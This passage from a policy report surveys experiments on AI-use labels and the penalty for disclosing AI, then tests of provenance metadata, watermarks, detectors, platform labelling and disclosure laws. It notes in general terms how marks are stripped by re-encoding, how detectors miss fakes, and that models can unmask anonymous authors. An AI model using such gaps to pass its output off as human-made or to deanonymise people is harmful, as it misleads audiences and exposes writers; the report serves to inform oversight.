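| 100% | −9.1 | −9.1 |

The 27 per cent row matches the share of AI political ads on Wesleyan's October list that carried a disclaimer. At that rate, labels would lower average belief in fakes by a point or two, if they have the same effect on political ads as on Instagram posts.

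But the averages don't account for who does the labelling. If deceivers label nothing, as in the selection problem described earlier, belief in their fakes rises by the full 1.1 or 1.9 points, however many harmless ads carry a label. So a rule that most people obey can still help the few who don't, though by a small amount per viewer.

The formula also uses the same gain in belief for each unlabelled fake whether labels are common or rare. In the experiment, half of the AI images had labels. If the gain shrinks in proportion to the labelling rate, it is only 0.38 points at a rate of 10 per cent. Out of 100 fakes, the ten labelled ones then lose 91 points of belief in total and the 90 unlabelled ones gain 34. Under this assumption, labels reduce overall belief in fakes at every labelling rate. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared people who had seen labels with people who had not, so their results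 cannot show which assumption is right. An experiment that varied the share of labelled posts could test this.

### Whether people notice

Nearly all the labels in these experiments were easier to see than real ones. Spearing and colleagues showed the warning alone on the screen for at least five seconds before the video. Wittenberg and colleagues used a small banner under the image, which is closer to a platform's own notice, and some participants said they missed it at first. These participants were paid to focus on a single post in a survey, so people scrolling through hundreds of posts would presumably miss more labels.

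The experiments also excluded many of the people most likely to miss a label, even though campaigns have to reach voters like them. Wittenberg and colleagues turned away nearly a fifth of those who agreed to take part in their first experiment because they failed simple attention checks. Clark and Lewandowsky dropped people who could not say where the bribe money was hidden, which the video showed only in its last seconds.

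Timing probably matters too. Clark and Lewandowsky gave their warning before the video, and it still failed to neutralise the confession's effect. A notice at the end, like those on some of Blakeman's ads, is unlikely to work better.

People who notice a label must also understand it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe work by Epstein and others in which people took "AI Generated" to describe how content was made, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead. They also describe a comparison by Gamage and others of ten label designs. All ten led people to think that AI had made or edited the content, but how much people trusted the label depended on its design. *Unspectacular Feed*, the study of AI credits mentioned earlier, notes that researchers know less about labels tied to the altered part of an image. Such a label might tell a viewer, for example,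 that the crowd is real but the speech is not.

The volunteers differed from typical voters. Most of these studies recruited people from online survey panels, whose members may know more about AI than most people do. The German participants were 31 years old on average, and about 85 per cent had the highest level of schooling. Gallegos and colleagues found some sign that older Americans reacted more negatively to an AI label than to a human one, by about 3 points, so labels might affect an electorate more than a panel.

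The experiments also do not show how people respond after seeing many labels. Most participants saw one message or one short series, and said what they would share without sharing anything. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that even their successful notice could become less effective as people get used to it.

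## Experiments on how people treat those who disclose AI

An AI label can hurt the sender of an argument even when the argument remains as persuasive as before. This loss, called the disclosure penalty, gives those required to disclose a reason to stay silent. Researchers have measured penalties ranging from no loss to a four-fifths drop in sales. Much of the variation depends on who discloses, what they disclose, and whether the audience had already assumed it.

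### Sales calls and shop chats

The most quoted estimate of how much disclosing AI reduces sales comes from *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019). The paper analysed a field experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from either a chatbot or a human. The customers belonged to a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a release from the study's publisher, INFORMS. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed before the conversation that it was a bot, purchases fell by more than 79.7 per cent.

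Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, and they thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. But these bots followed a tight script, and in 2019 few people had held a fluent conversation with software. Even then, Luo and colleagues found that sales fell less among customers with experience of AI. Sales also fell less when disclosure came late in the process, which helps the seller but not a customer who wanted to know before talking. EU law now requires notice at the start.

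A larger experiment with voice bots found a much smaller penalty for disclosure. Yuqian Xu, who studies business operations at the University of North Carolina, and colleagues worked with a truck-sharing platform in Asia whose voice bot phones drivers to offer them loads. They randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to different versions of the call. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* reports that disclosing at the start that the caller was a chatbot cut the probability of a response by around 11 per cent. Interjections and filler words, such as "um", raised it by more than 5.6 per cent, and still improved results when combined with disclosure.

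UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design* (September 2023) presents this as a way for companies to be honest without losing business. That is true for drivers who hear the opening sentence, but a driver who misses it then hears hesitations meant to make software sound like a person.

The freight experiment predates today's voice models. *Justification for AI Use* (Grabe and Lübke, 2025) is a registered trial in which an AI agent using a current voice model phones 8,000 customers of a technology company to arrange appointments. Half hear an extra sentence about why an AI is calling, such as the chance of an earlier appointment. The trial registry lists no results yet.

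For text, the best recent evidence comes from a company testing its own product. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of the company's sales agent, Javo, on 100 websites between May and September 2026. Javo introduced itself by saying "I'm an AI shopping assistant". On 20 sites that also had human staff answering chats, 11.26 per cent of visitors who engaged with Javo bought or booked, compared with 11.20 per cent of those who engaged with a person.

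Tannenbaum did not test an agent that kept quiet about being AI, so the trial cannot measure the penalty directly, but it makes a penalty like the one in 2019 very hard to believe. If disclosure still reduced sales by 79.7 per cent, the same agent would have sold to about 55 per cent of engaged visitors without disclosing, on sites where human staff sold to 11 per cent. A loss of 11 per cent, like the one among truck drivers, would not be detectable in these figures, because the agent would then have sold to only 12.7 per cent without disclosing. Shoppers who dislike AI may also have closed the window without typing anything, which would remove them from the count. And people who open a chat on a shop's website have chosen to start the conversation, unlike people who answer a sales call.

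### When a label costs sales because people believe it

Disclosing AI use can lose a business money without making people more suspicious. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports a field experiment with 152,634 users of a car marketplace in Asia from November 2024 to August 2025. Product pages showed a short summary of customer reviews. Some summaries listed strengths and weaknesses, others only strengths, and the label credited the summary to AI, to a human editor or to nobody. Each of the seven groups had about 21,800 people, and the cars cost about $62,000 on average.

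| Label on the summary | Strengths and weaknesses: dealer appointments | Strengths and weaknesses: cars bought | Strengths only: dealer appointments | Strengths only: cars bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.51% | 70 | 2.70% | 85 |
| "Human Editor-Generated" | 2.41% | 97 | 2.70% | 110 |
| "AI-Generated" | 2.97% | 38 | 2.47% | 87 |

People who saw no summary at all made appointments 2.49 per cent of the time and bought 60 cars.

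With balanced summaries, the AI label increased appointments but nearly halved purchases. Choi and colleagues think buyers believed the AI had read all the reviews systematically, and so took the praise and the criticism more seriously. The praise was enough to get them to a dealer, but the criticism mattered more when they had to commit money. Positive-only summaries contained no criticism, and the label barely changed purchases.

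Few cars were sold, and the explanation is the researchers' interpretation. If it is right, the marketplace lost sales because the label made buyers better informed. Those lost sales would give it the same reason to drop the label as a company whose customers were simply prejudiced against AI. It could also keep the label but leave the cars' weaknesses out of the summary, which would leave buyers worse off than a balanced summary without a label.

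### Cooperation with bots

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), used a repeated prisoner's dilemma to separate what a partner does from what people think the partner is. In each round, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both earn more when both cooperate than when both defect, but in any single round each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

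The 698 participants played at least 50 rounds, some with another person and some with an algorithm that rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. The researchers told about half of the players the truth about their partner. They lied to the rest, telling them that a human partner was a bot or that a bot was human.

Players cooperated 46 per cent of the time with bots and 41 per cent with humans. Most of the bots' advantage came from keeping cooperation steady, while cooperation between people declined. But players cooperated about ten percentage points less with bots they knew to be bots, which eliminated the advantage. In the first round, players did not treat supposed bots and supposed humans significantly differently. From the second round on, they cooperated less with a supposed bot even when it had made the same moves as a supposed human.

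The researchers then tried to remedy this without deception, telling 190 other participants that people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human. The advice had little effect on their behaviour. Their scepticism probably reduced their earnings, since players who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58).

The 2019 bots chose moves but did not talk, so the experiment is weak evidence about how people treat chatbots today. It is still one of the few experiments that change only the label and hold behaviour constant.

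### People who admit to using AI at work

People who admit to using AI can lose standing, whereas a bot's operator loses sales or cooperation by disclosing. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. In every experiment, people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI.

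Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students' trust in a professor dropped 16 per cent when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18 per cent less when its advertisements disclosed AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less. Trust still fell when the person said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed the output. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in a study of 547 people who judged written messages, also found a penalty, both for messages AI had written entirely and for those it had only assisted with.

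Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to reduced legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job in the accepted way. In their account, people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, and admitting to AI use draws attention to the lack of it. A follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, divides legitimacy into typicality (roughly, whether the person works as others in the role do), commitment (whether they care enough) and authenticity (whether the work is really theirs). In its experiment, disclosure lowered all three, which in turn lowered trust.

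Good work may not protect a writer who discloses AI use. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews an experiment by Rae in which readers trusted the quality of a text equally whether or not its writer had used AI, but thought the AI-using writer less qualified and less hard-working. A lawyer with a flawless brief could be judged the same way, which may partly explain why Canada's Federal Court received so few declarations of AI use.

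The best argument for disclosure in these experiments is that trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed the AI use, for example with a detector. This gives some support to Wu and colleagues' assumption, described earlier, that creators who get caught lose their audience's trust. But if exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, people who think the chance of exposure is below one half can still expect to lose less trust by staying silent. Schilke and Reimann therefore expect fear of exposure to make people comply only where an organisation strictly enforces its policy.

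### Candidates whose ads carry a disclaimer

Political campaigns face the same choice. In 2024 Scott Babwah Brennen, who doubts that voters notice disclaimers, led an experiment at New York University in which participants watched ads for invented candidates in invented county commission races. About 1,000 people took part, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. The ads carried the label required by Michigan, the one required by Florida, or no label.

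In Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), Brennen said that viewers who saw a label rated the candidate behind the ad as less trustworthy and less appealing. The effects were small, partly because many viewers never noticed the label. They appeared when people judged candidates of their own party or of no party. Ratings of the other party's candidates were already so low that they had little room to fall.

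This matters to a campaign because, as Brennen points out, political ads rarely change which candidate people choose but can help with turnout and fundraising among supporters, the people the labels put off.

The results for attack ads surprised Brennen most. Viewers rated the attacker and the target about equally when the ad had no label. Adding a label significantly lowered the attacker's ratings but did not change the target's, which gives attackers another reason to leave it off. The label did not repair the damage to the target, much as many viewers of the fake bribery video still believed the official was guilty despite warnings.

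The main evidence on harmless uses comes from the trade association of American political consultants, whose members would rather not carry disclaimers. Its research helped persuade the chair of California's campaign regulator that labels change how voters read an ad. According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, the association's foundation made two versions of an ad for a mock mayoral race, one with no AI content and one with the same script but an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. Different viewers saw each version with and without the words "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions from moment to moment.

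Approval dropped sharply when the disclaimer appeared, even on the ad that contained no AI. Viewers then paid closer attention and became more critical. Disclaimers in large type lowered trust, and many viewers missed the ones in small type. People familiar with technology were less likely to report a loss of trust.

This shows that the words alone can do damage, but not that viewers were unfair. They read that the ad was "manipulated" and reasonably believed it, though it was false. The study is a better argument against sweeping wording than against disclosure. Sweeping wording would require a campaign that used AI to clean up a soundtrack to run a sentence that seems to admit fraud.

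### Where disclosure costs nothing

Some experiments find no penalty for disclosing AI. MediaScience, an advertising research firm, tested four ways of labelling video ads as AI-generated, and none lowered any measure of the ads' performance, according to TV Technology's *Study*. The labels made more viewers realise that AI had made the ads, so some viewers had noticed them. The firm limits its conclusion to well-made ads. Voters have more reason than shoppers to mind AI in ads, because a political ad can mislead them about a candidate's character.

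Clearer notices may even help. Le, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Saying “It's AI”*, found that when people felt an ad explained clearly what AI had done in making it, they considered the process more credible and liked the ad more. But this compares clear notices with vague ones, and an advertiser deciding whether to disclose needs to know how a clear notice compares with no notice. In journalism, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared notices with different amounts of detail and found that not every disclosure lowered readers' trust.

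A notice also does little harm when it tells people nothing new, which is probably why the plain AI label made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment. The customers in 2019 presumably thought an ordinary sales call came from a human until the bot disclosed that it was a bot. The penalty for bots should therefore shrink as people come to expect software in a chat window, and rules requiring shop and service chatbots to disclose AI may already do businesses little harm.

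It is less clear whether the penalty is fading for people who use AI in their own work. Ober reports that trust fell even among evaluators who used AI often, although a positive view of technology reduced the loss a little. Schilke and Reimann think the penalty might fade as AI use becomes normal, but leave the question open. Shoppers seem to be getting more comfortable with AI. In Invoca's *AI in Customer Experience* (2026), a vendor's survey, the share who said AI had made their buying experience worse fell from 29 per cent in 2025 to 18 per cent in 2026. General opinion of AI remains poor, however. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) cites a May 2026 poll in which 16 per cent of registered American voters called AI mostly good and 35 per cent mostly bad. To settle whether the penalty is fading, researchers would need to repeat one experiment every year or two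 with the same wording, and nobody seems to have published such a series.

### Why people ask for labels and then punish them

People say they want disclosure, often by large margins. Aissist, a company that sells customer-service AI, quotes a 2026 survey by the communications firm Twilio in which 76 per cent of consumers wanted AI to identify itself. In the same survey, 81 per cent of brands said their AI does so immediately, but only 22 per cent of consumers agreed. The figures don't show whether brands are overstating their disclosure or customers are missing the notices.

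Participants in the New York University experiment gave the least support to the approach that most states had adopted, which requires labels only on deceptive uses of AI. Participants from both parties preferred a disclaimer on any ad that used AI, even if the use was not deceptive, according to press coverage quoted in Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds* (2024). About two-thirds of the readers in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* preferred detailed notices, and most of those who preferred a single line wanted the detail available on request.

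People can consistently want AI use to be labeled and think less of those who disclose it, because they ask for information in order to use it. A buyer who asks whether a used car has been in a crash also intends to pay less if it has. Schilke says that people who disclose earn some trust by being honest but can lose more because of what they disclose.

Surveys also ask people about labels as readers and customers, who lose nothing when AI use is disclosed. People who could lose from a label may think differently, and an industry survey of campaign consultants, reported by FiftyPlusOne, partly tests this. Only 20 per cent of Republican consultants, 11 per cent of Democratic ones and 6 per cent of nonpartisan ones thought it ethical to make an entire ad with AI without telling the public. Yet most of the AI ads that Wesleyan found had no disclaimer. Even allowing for ads that used AI only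 in part, disapproval alone does not seem to get labels onto ads.

### Information or prejudice

How lawmakers should respond depends on whether the penalty for disclosing AI reflects a sensible use of information or a bias against sound work. The attack-ad result looks like a sensible use of information, because voters learned that a candidate had used fabricated material against a rival and marked down only that candidate. A legislator who reads the penalty this way should want it to be effective, and should fund efforts to catch sponsors who leave the label off. Softening the notice would only hide information that voters have a right to consider.

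The prisoner's dilemma experiment is the clearest case of prejudice, because players treated the same moves differently depending on the label, probably to their own disadvantage. The lost sales are harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues attribute them to a bias against machines, since the bots were as good at selling as proficient staff. But a bot can be good at selling customers things they don't need. Nobody checked afterwards whether the customers who refused were better or worse off, so some of the refusals may have been sensible.

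A student may accept that grading software marks accurately and still feel owed a professor's attention. Better evidence of accuracy would not answer this objection, which is about how the professor did the job.

Where the penalty for disclosing AI comes mostly from prejudice, a broad duty to disclose penalizes honest people for using a tool well. Lawmakers could then exempt minor help such as proofreading, or let evaluators judge the work before they learn how it was made. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen so that the jury cannot see who is playing. They also note that the idea is hard to extend to bots, since a bot cannot ask permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a bot. People would have to agree in advance to a policy that applies to everyone.

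A customer's right to know what they are talking to doesn't depend on these findings. It is a strong reason to require bots to identify themselves, and the penalty for doing so now seems small. The right is a weaker reason to make a designer declare every AI-tidied background, because the client is still dealing with a person who answers for the result.

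## Tests of watermarks, metadata and AI detectors

An enforcer who suspects undisclosed AI use can check a file's provenance metadata, look for a watermark, or use a detector that analyzes the content itself. Metadata and watermarks exist only if the maker of the AI tool added them, but anyone can run a detector on a finished text or image.

### Signed records under the C2PA standard

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the main standard for provenance metadata. A file acquires its history in five steps:

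1. The camera or image generator that creates the file writes a manifest, a list of statements such as the tool's name, the date and any use of AI.
2. It adds a hash, a short code computed from the file's exact contents.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key, and a certificate links that key to a company.
4. Editing software that supports the standard adds a new signed manifest for each round of changes.
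5. A checking program verifies the signatures and recomputes the hash, which no longer matches if the protected content has changed.

Forging such a record should require a company's secret key, so a valid manifest that names an image generator is strong evidence of AI use. But according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), C2PA's designers did not build it to establish authenticity, and its checks skip certain parts of the file. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that a signature also cannot reveal unrecorded edits or show that a scene is true.

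A missing manifest proves nothing about whether AI made a file, because screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes remove it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested this on 21 September 2026 with 17 images and videos they had made using ten AI tools. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable signs of AI. The researchers posted the files on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, downloaded what they could, and found that most of the signs had gone. The main exceptions were signals that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools can read. An election official who downloads an unlabelled ad will therefore usually find no manifest, whether or not AI made the ad.

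The standard offers a partial remedy, a soft binding, that lets a checker find the lost manifest in an online store. A soft binding is either a watermark or a fingerprint, which is a code computed from the picture and matched against a registry. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) tested both on the same altered images in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*. At least one worked on 69 per cent of the copies.

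### Watermarks in text, images and video

A language model writes one word at a time and often has several equally good words to choose from. Normally a random number determines which one it uses. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes replacing that number with one computed from a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

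Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. Suppose, as a simplification, that each choice is between two equally good words and the key always picks one of them. A person who has never seen the key would match each pick by luck half the time. Five matches out of five would happen by chance once in 32 texts, but 20 out of 20 only about once in a million. Real schemes are subtler, but they also need many free choices. Anthropic says detection works poorly on short passages, and that factual statements and computer code leave little room for a mark.

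A watermark match shows that Claude was probably involved at some point, but not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. Each company has its own key, so a judge would have to check a brief against every major provider's. Without a match, the author could be a person, an unmarked model or someone who thoroughly rewrote a model's output.

Images can be watermarked with one program that adds a faint pattern to the finished picture and another that detects it. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google has marked over ten billion images and video frames this way. In tests of a version that Google offers to partners, the detector found 99.98 per cent of marked images, on average after common alterations, when set to wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of unmarked ones. These figures come from Google itself.

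Publicly available watermarks vary much more. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested 25 image watermarking set-ups against 32 routine changes, including compression, resizing and cropping. For every version of one system, TrustMark, the standard detector also reported a mark on 5.9 to 15.3 per cent of unmarked images. Testing for a specific expected code guards against such errors, but an enforcer can do that only if the AI company shares the code in its watermark.

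Watermarks are even harder to preserve in video. Saving or sharing a video almost always compresses it, which discards the fine detail where many watermarks sit, according to *COVER* (2026).

Many AI images can lack a watermark even when the company that made them has adopted watermarking. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) examined images from the week after OpenAI launched GPT-Image-2. Google's SynthID mark was in 36 of 200 AI images and in none of 200 others. Finding the mark was therefore very good evidence that an image was AI-generated, but checking for it would have missed 82 per cent of the AI images.

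### Detectors that classify finished content

Detectors work without the AI company's cooperation. Developers train a model on examples of human and AI work, and it estimates which group a new item belongs to. The best text detectors have become very good.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, with general AI models that were simply asked who had written a text. Across 36,427 documents, Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97 per cent of the fully AI-written texts. Pangram flagged none of 9,687 English texts by people as AI-written, and Gemini flagged one.

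Detectors are less reliable on text that is not in English or not fully AI-written. Pangram 4 caught only 71 per cent of AI texts in a non-English test reported in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), although it flagged just two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran the detector GPTZero on application essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero rarely labelled these essays "AI", but false alarms were about ten times as common when "mixed" labels and low-confidence results were also counted. Good detectors can also give different results for the same text. Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 1,000 of the newspaper articles they had sorted with an older version of Pangram, and the two detectors gave different answers on 118.

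Image detectors are much weaker, mainly because each new generator leaves different traces. In tests reported in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), one ready-made tool, B-Free, scored 98.9 per cent on images from an early Stable Diffusion model and 72.1 per cent on images from GPT-Image-2. The other tools tested scored between 49 and 75 per cent on GPT-Image-2. Retraining the tools did not close the gap.

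*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 638 real photographs and 600 fakes that had circulated as evidence for claims about public events. All ten specialised detectors did worse than on standard tests, and for 37 per cent of the fakes, at least three-quarters of the detectors labelled the image real.

For video, the best recent evidence comes from platforms' own systems. YouTube introduced an internal detector in May 2026, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found a sharp rise in labels on Shorts uploaded in the following quarter. In their upload test, YouTube labelled a video from the AI company Luma that carried no machine-readable signal, so the detector probably identified it. Creators can remove the labels the detector applies, but not those based on more reliable signals.

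### False accusations and the base rate

The reliability of a detector's flags depends on how common AI use is, as well as on the detector's accuracy. If AI wrote 5 per cent of 10,000 court filings, a detector that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest would flag 450 AI-written filings and 190 human-written ones. About three in ten of its flags would be false.

The table repeats the calculation for other levels of AI use, and for a detector with the rates Desai and colleagues measured for Gemini (97 per cent caught, 0.01 per cent wrongly flagged).

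| Share of filings written by AI | 90% / 2% detector: true and false flags | False share of flags | 97% / 0.01% detector: true and false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 and 198 | 69% | 97 and about 1 |
| 5% | 450 and 190 | 30% | 485 and about 1 |
| 20% | 1,800 and 160 | 8% | 1,940 and about 1 |

The last column may show something close to a solution for fully AI-written English prose. But none of these tests included legal briefs, whose many stock phrases and copied passages might raise the false-alarm rate. Pangram's perfect score on 9,687 texts is also compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of about 0.03 per cent, or three false accusations in this example.

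A correct flag shows that AI probably wrote the text, but a lawyer breaches the rule only if they had to declare that and failed to. In Canada's Federal Court, whether they had to declare it depends on how they used the tool, which a detector's score cannot show. Lawyers also need evidence they can contest. Frontier models can explain their verdicts with quotations, which is better than a score alone, but an argument about style is still weak grounds for a fine.

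Detectors are better suited to choosing whom to audit. A court could ask whoever wrote a flagged filing for drafts and version histories, and check its citations first. In the incentive model, if a detector catches 90 per cent of AI-written briefs and the court successfully follows up one flag in five, the chance of exposure rises from almost nothing to 18 per cent. Screening is also affordable. Desai and colleagues give Pangram's price as five cents per 100 words, so 10,000 briefs of 5,000 words would cost $25,000, and GPT-6.1 Sol would cost about a fourteenth of that.

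Requiring two detectors to agree makes a flag more reliable. On 4,000 images in *Abductive Corroboration*, this cut false positives per true positive from 0.22 to 0.02. It also lets more fakes through, because a fake goes unflagged if either detector misses it.

A detector can also measure compliance without accusing anyone. If it flags a share f of all filings, catches a share t of AI-written ones and wrongly flags a share w of the others, the true share of AI-written filings is

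(f − w) ÷ (t − w).

In the example, 640 flags in 10,000 filings give (0.064 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), or 5 per cent. Canada's Federal Court could estimate how many filers ignore its rule by comparing such a figure with its three or four declarations.

The same technology threatens privacy. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could identify who wrote 55 per cent of 15,000 unpublished anonymous academic reviews, and the account behind 69 per cent of comments by very active Reddit users. An official who runs anonymous political posts through such a model to look for bots could learn who wrote them, which is close to the harm that Lamo and Calo warned about.

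### What platforms do with AI posts

Enforcement is easiest when a platform reads a file's AI signals and adds the label itself. In autumn 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested whether platforms do this by publishing 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms labelled 169 of them (33 per cent). Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

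Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 new images and videos and reported in March 2026 that every platform except Instagram had improved. The September experiment by Rijsbosch and colleagues was smaller but used ten AI tools instead of three.

| | Indicator, 2025 | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Not given | 14% | 82% |
| TikTok | Own tool's videos only | About a third | 59% |
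| YouTube | Not given | About half | 63% |
| LinkedIn | Not given | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 55% | 67% | Not tested |
| X | Not tested | Not tested | 41% |
| All uploads | 33% | Not given | 61% |

The rise from 33 to 61 per cent is encouraging, but the studies used different platforms and files. Instagram's jump may largely reflect which generators the testers chose, since Indicator found that Meta did not seem to attach C2PA records to images from its own website. Results can also get worse. The standards body IPTC reports that YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models in March but missed a video from OpenAI in September.

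These tests used fresh files from people who wanted the platforms to succeed. Rijsbosch and colleagues also searched for topics such as war, floods and Donald Trump to find out what ordinary users see. They checked 400 posts by hand and judged 43 to be deepfakes, of which 14 (33 per cent) carried a platform label. With so few deepfakes, the true rate could be from about 20 to 48 per cent. The researchers counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs, so the most convincing fakes are probably missing. The median deepfake in their full sample had 160,000 views.

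### Rules for model makers and platforms

Users who set out to deceive will skip the label, so lawmakers have begun to put duties on the companies whose tools and sites those users need.

| Rule | Who must act | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of generative AI systems | Mark audio, images, video and text in machine-readable form | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems |
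| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Professional users of AI | Visibly disclose deepfakes and some public-interest text | 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 942 | Makers of AI systems with over 1 million monthly users | Hide a disclosure in images, video and audio; offer a visible one and a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
| California AB 853 | Large platforms; sites that host AI systems; camera makers | Show provenance data and not knowingly strip it; not knowingly host systems that omit the marks; offer signed records on new devices | 1 January 2027 for platforms and hosts; 1 January 2028 for camera makers |
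| China's labelling measures | AI services and platforms | Add visible and hidden labels; check and label uploads | 1 September 2025 |

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Neither the Act nor the guidelines set a minimum detection rate. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, adds some practical detail. Signing it is voluntary, but the law firm Reed Smith (2026) notes that authorities may fine signatories less and will probably ask them for less information. Providers have until 2 February 2027 to make watermark detection work across companies, which should spare enforcers from checking each company separately.

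According to Search Engine Journal, about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the part on marking. This suggests that a common rule can overcome companies' incentive to leave their text unmarked. In 2024 OpenAI shelved a text watermark after almost 30 per cent of ChatGPT users in a survey said they would use ChatGPT less if it had one. A rule that also binds OpenAI's competitors leaves those users with fewer unmarked alternatives. Anthropic is marking its new models' text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the marks to Europe, so the EU's rule may eventually help American judges identify AI-written filings.

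Signatories have only promised to comply, and the grace period for older systems has barely ended. Before the duty applied, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig checked 50 popular image generators for *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content* (2025). They found machine-readable marks in 19 and visible marks in nine. Five of those nine let users remove the visible mark, for instance by paying.

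Article 50(4) has wide gaps. It does not bind people who use AI in a purely personal capacity, as many who post deepfakes do. Its duty for text covers only publications on matters of public interest and, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, does not apply if someone with legal responsibility has genuinely reviewed the text. It also does not cover platforms that only distribute other people's content. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way for the largest platforms to reduce risks, but does not strictly require them.

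From January 2027, California will bar large platforms from knowingly stripping out standard provenance data. The state's SB 942 does not cover text, so it will not help courts with AI-written briefs. Its civil penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. On 12 August 2026, ten days after SB 942 took effect, Indicator reported that it had found detection tools from six of 13 AI companies and had fooled all but one of the tools. That is a poor start, but it can't be read as a violation rate because SB 942 does not cover smaller companies.

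China goes furthest in making platforms act on uncertain evidence. A platform that finds a hidden label in a file must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the uploader declares AI use, the platform must say that the content may be AI-generated. If only the platform's own detector finds signs of AI, it must say that the content is suspected to be AI-generated. This grading suits the technology well because it presents a detector's guess with less certainty than a signed record. The audits described above covered no Chinese domestic apps, so they don't show how well platforms there comply.

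### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no company can add a mark to its output. Article 50 has no exemption for open-source AI systems, but according to Reed Smith, the Commission's guidelines treat a model on its own as a component that the marking duty doesn't cover. The duty therefore falls on whoever turns the model into an app, and if someone runs the model privately, there may be no provider to mark its output.

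The 2025 check of image generators included ten open-source systems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and found marks in two. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs build watermarks into some of their open models, but the researchers found no mark in many systems based on those models. AB 853's rule for hosting sites should help with casual users, because it makes unmarked systems harder to find, but it will not affect copies people already have.

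For these models, enforcers have only detectors to rely on. In the image tests above, ready-made tools scored between 41 and 80 per cent on Z-Image, an open-weight generator. Tracing a text to the lab whose model wrote it is also harder. According to Desai and colleagues, frontier models named the right lab for 98 per cent of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for at most 35 per cent of texts from eight other labs. A deceiver who deliberately picks an unmarked model is therefore safer from detection than an honest user of ChatGPT, which is the selection problem again.

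### Partly AI-made work

Most of the tests above check whether AI or a person made something, but much work is made by both. The EU's marking duty exempts tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially change what the user supplied. Under the EU's guidelines on deepfakes, an advertisement that shows a real product against an AI background needs no label, but an AI image that makes the product look better than it is needs one. Experts struggle to apply such distinctions consistently. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, researchers who coded social media posts reached only moderate to substantial agreement on the main categories and settled their disagreements by discussion.

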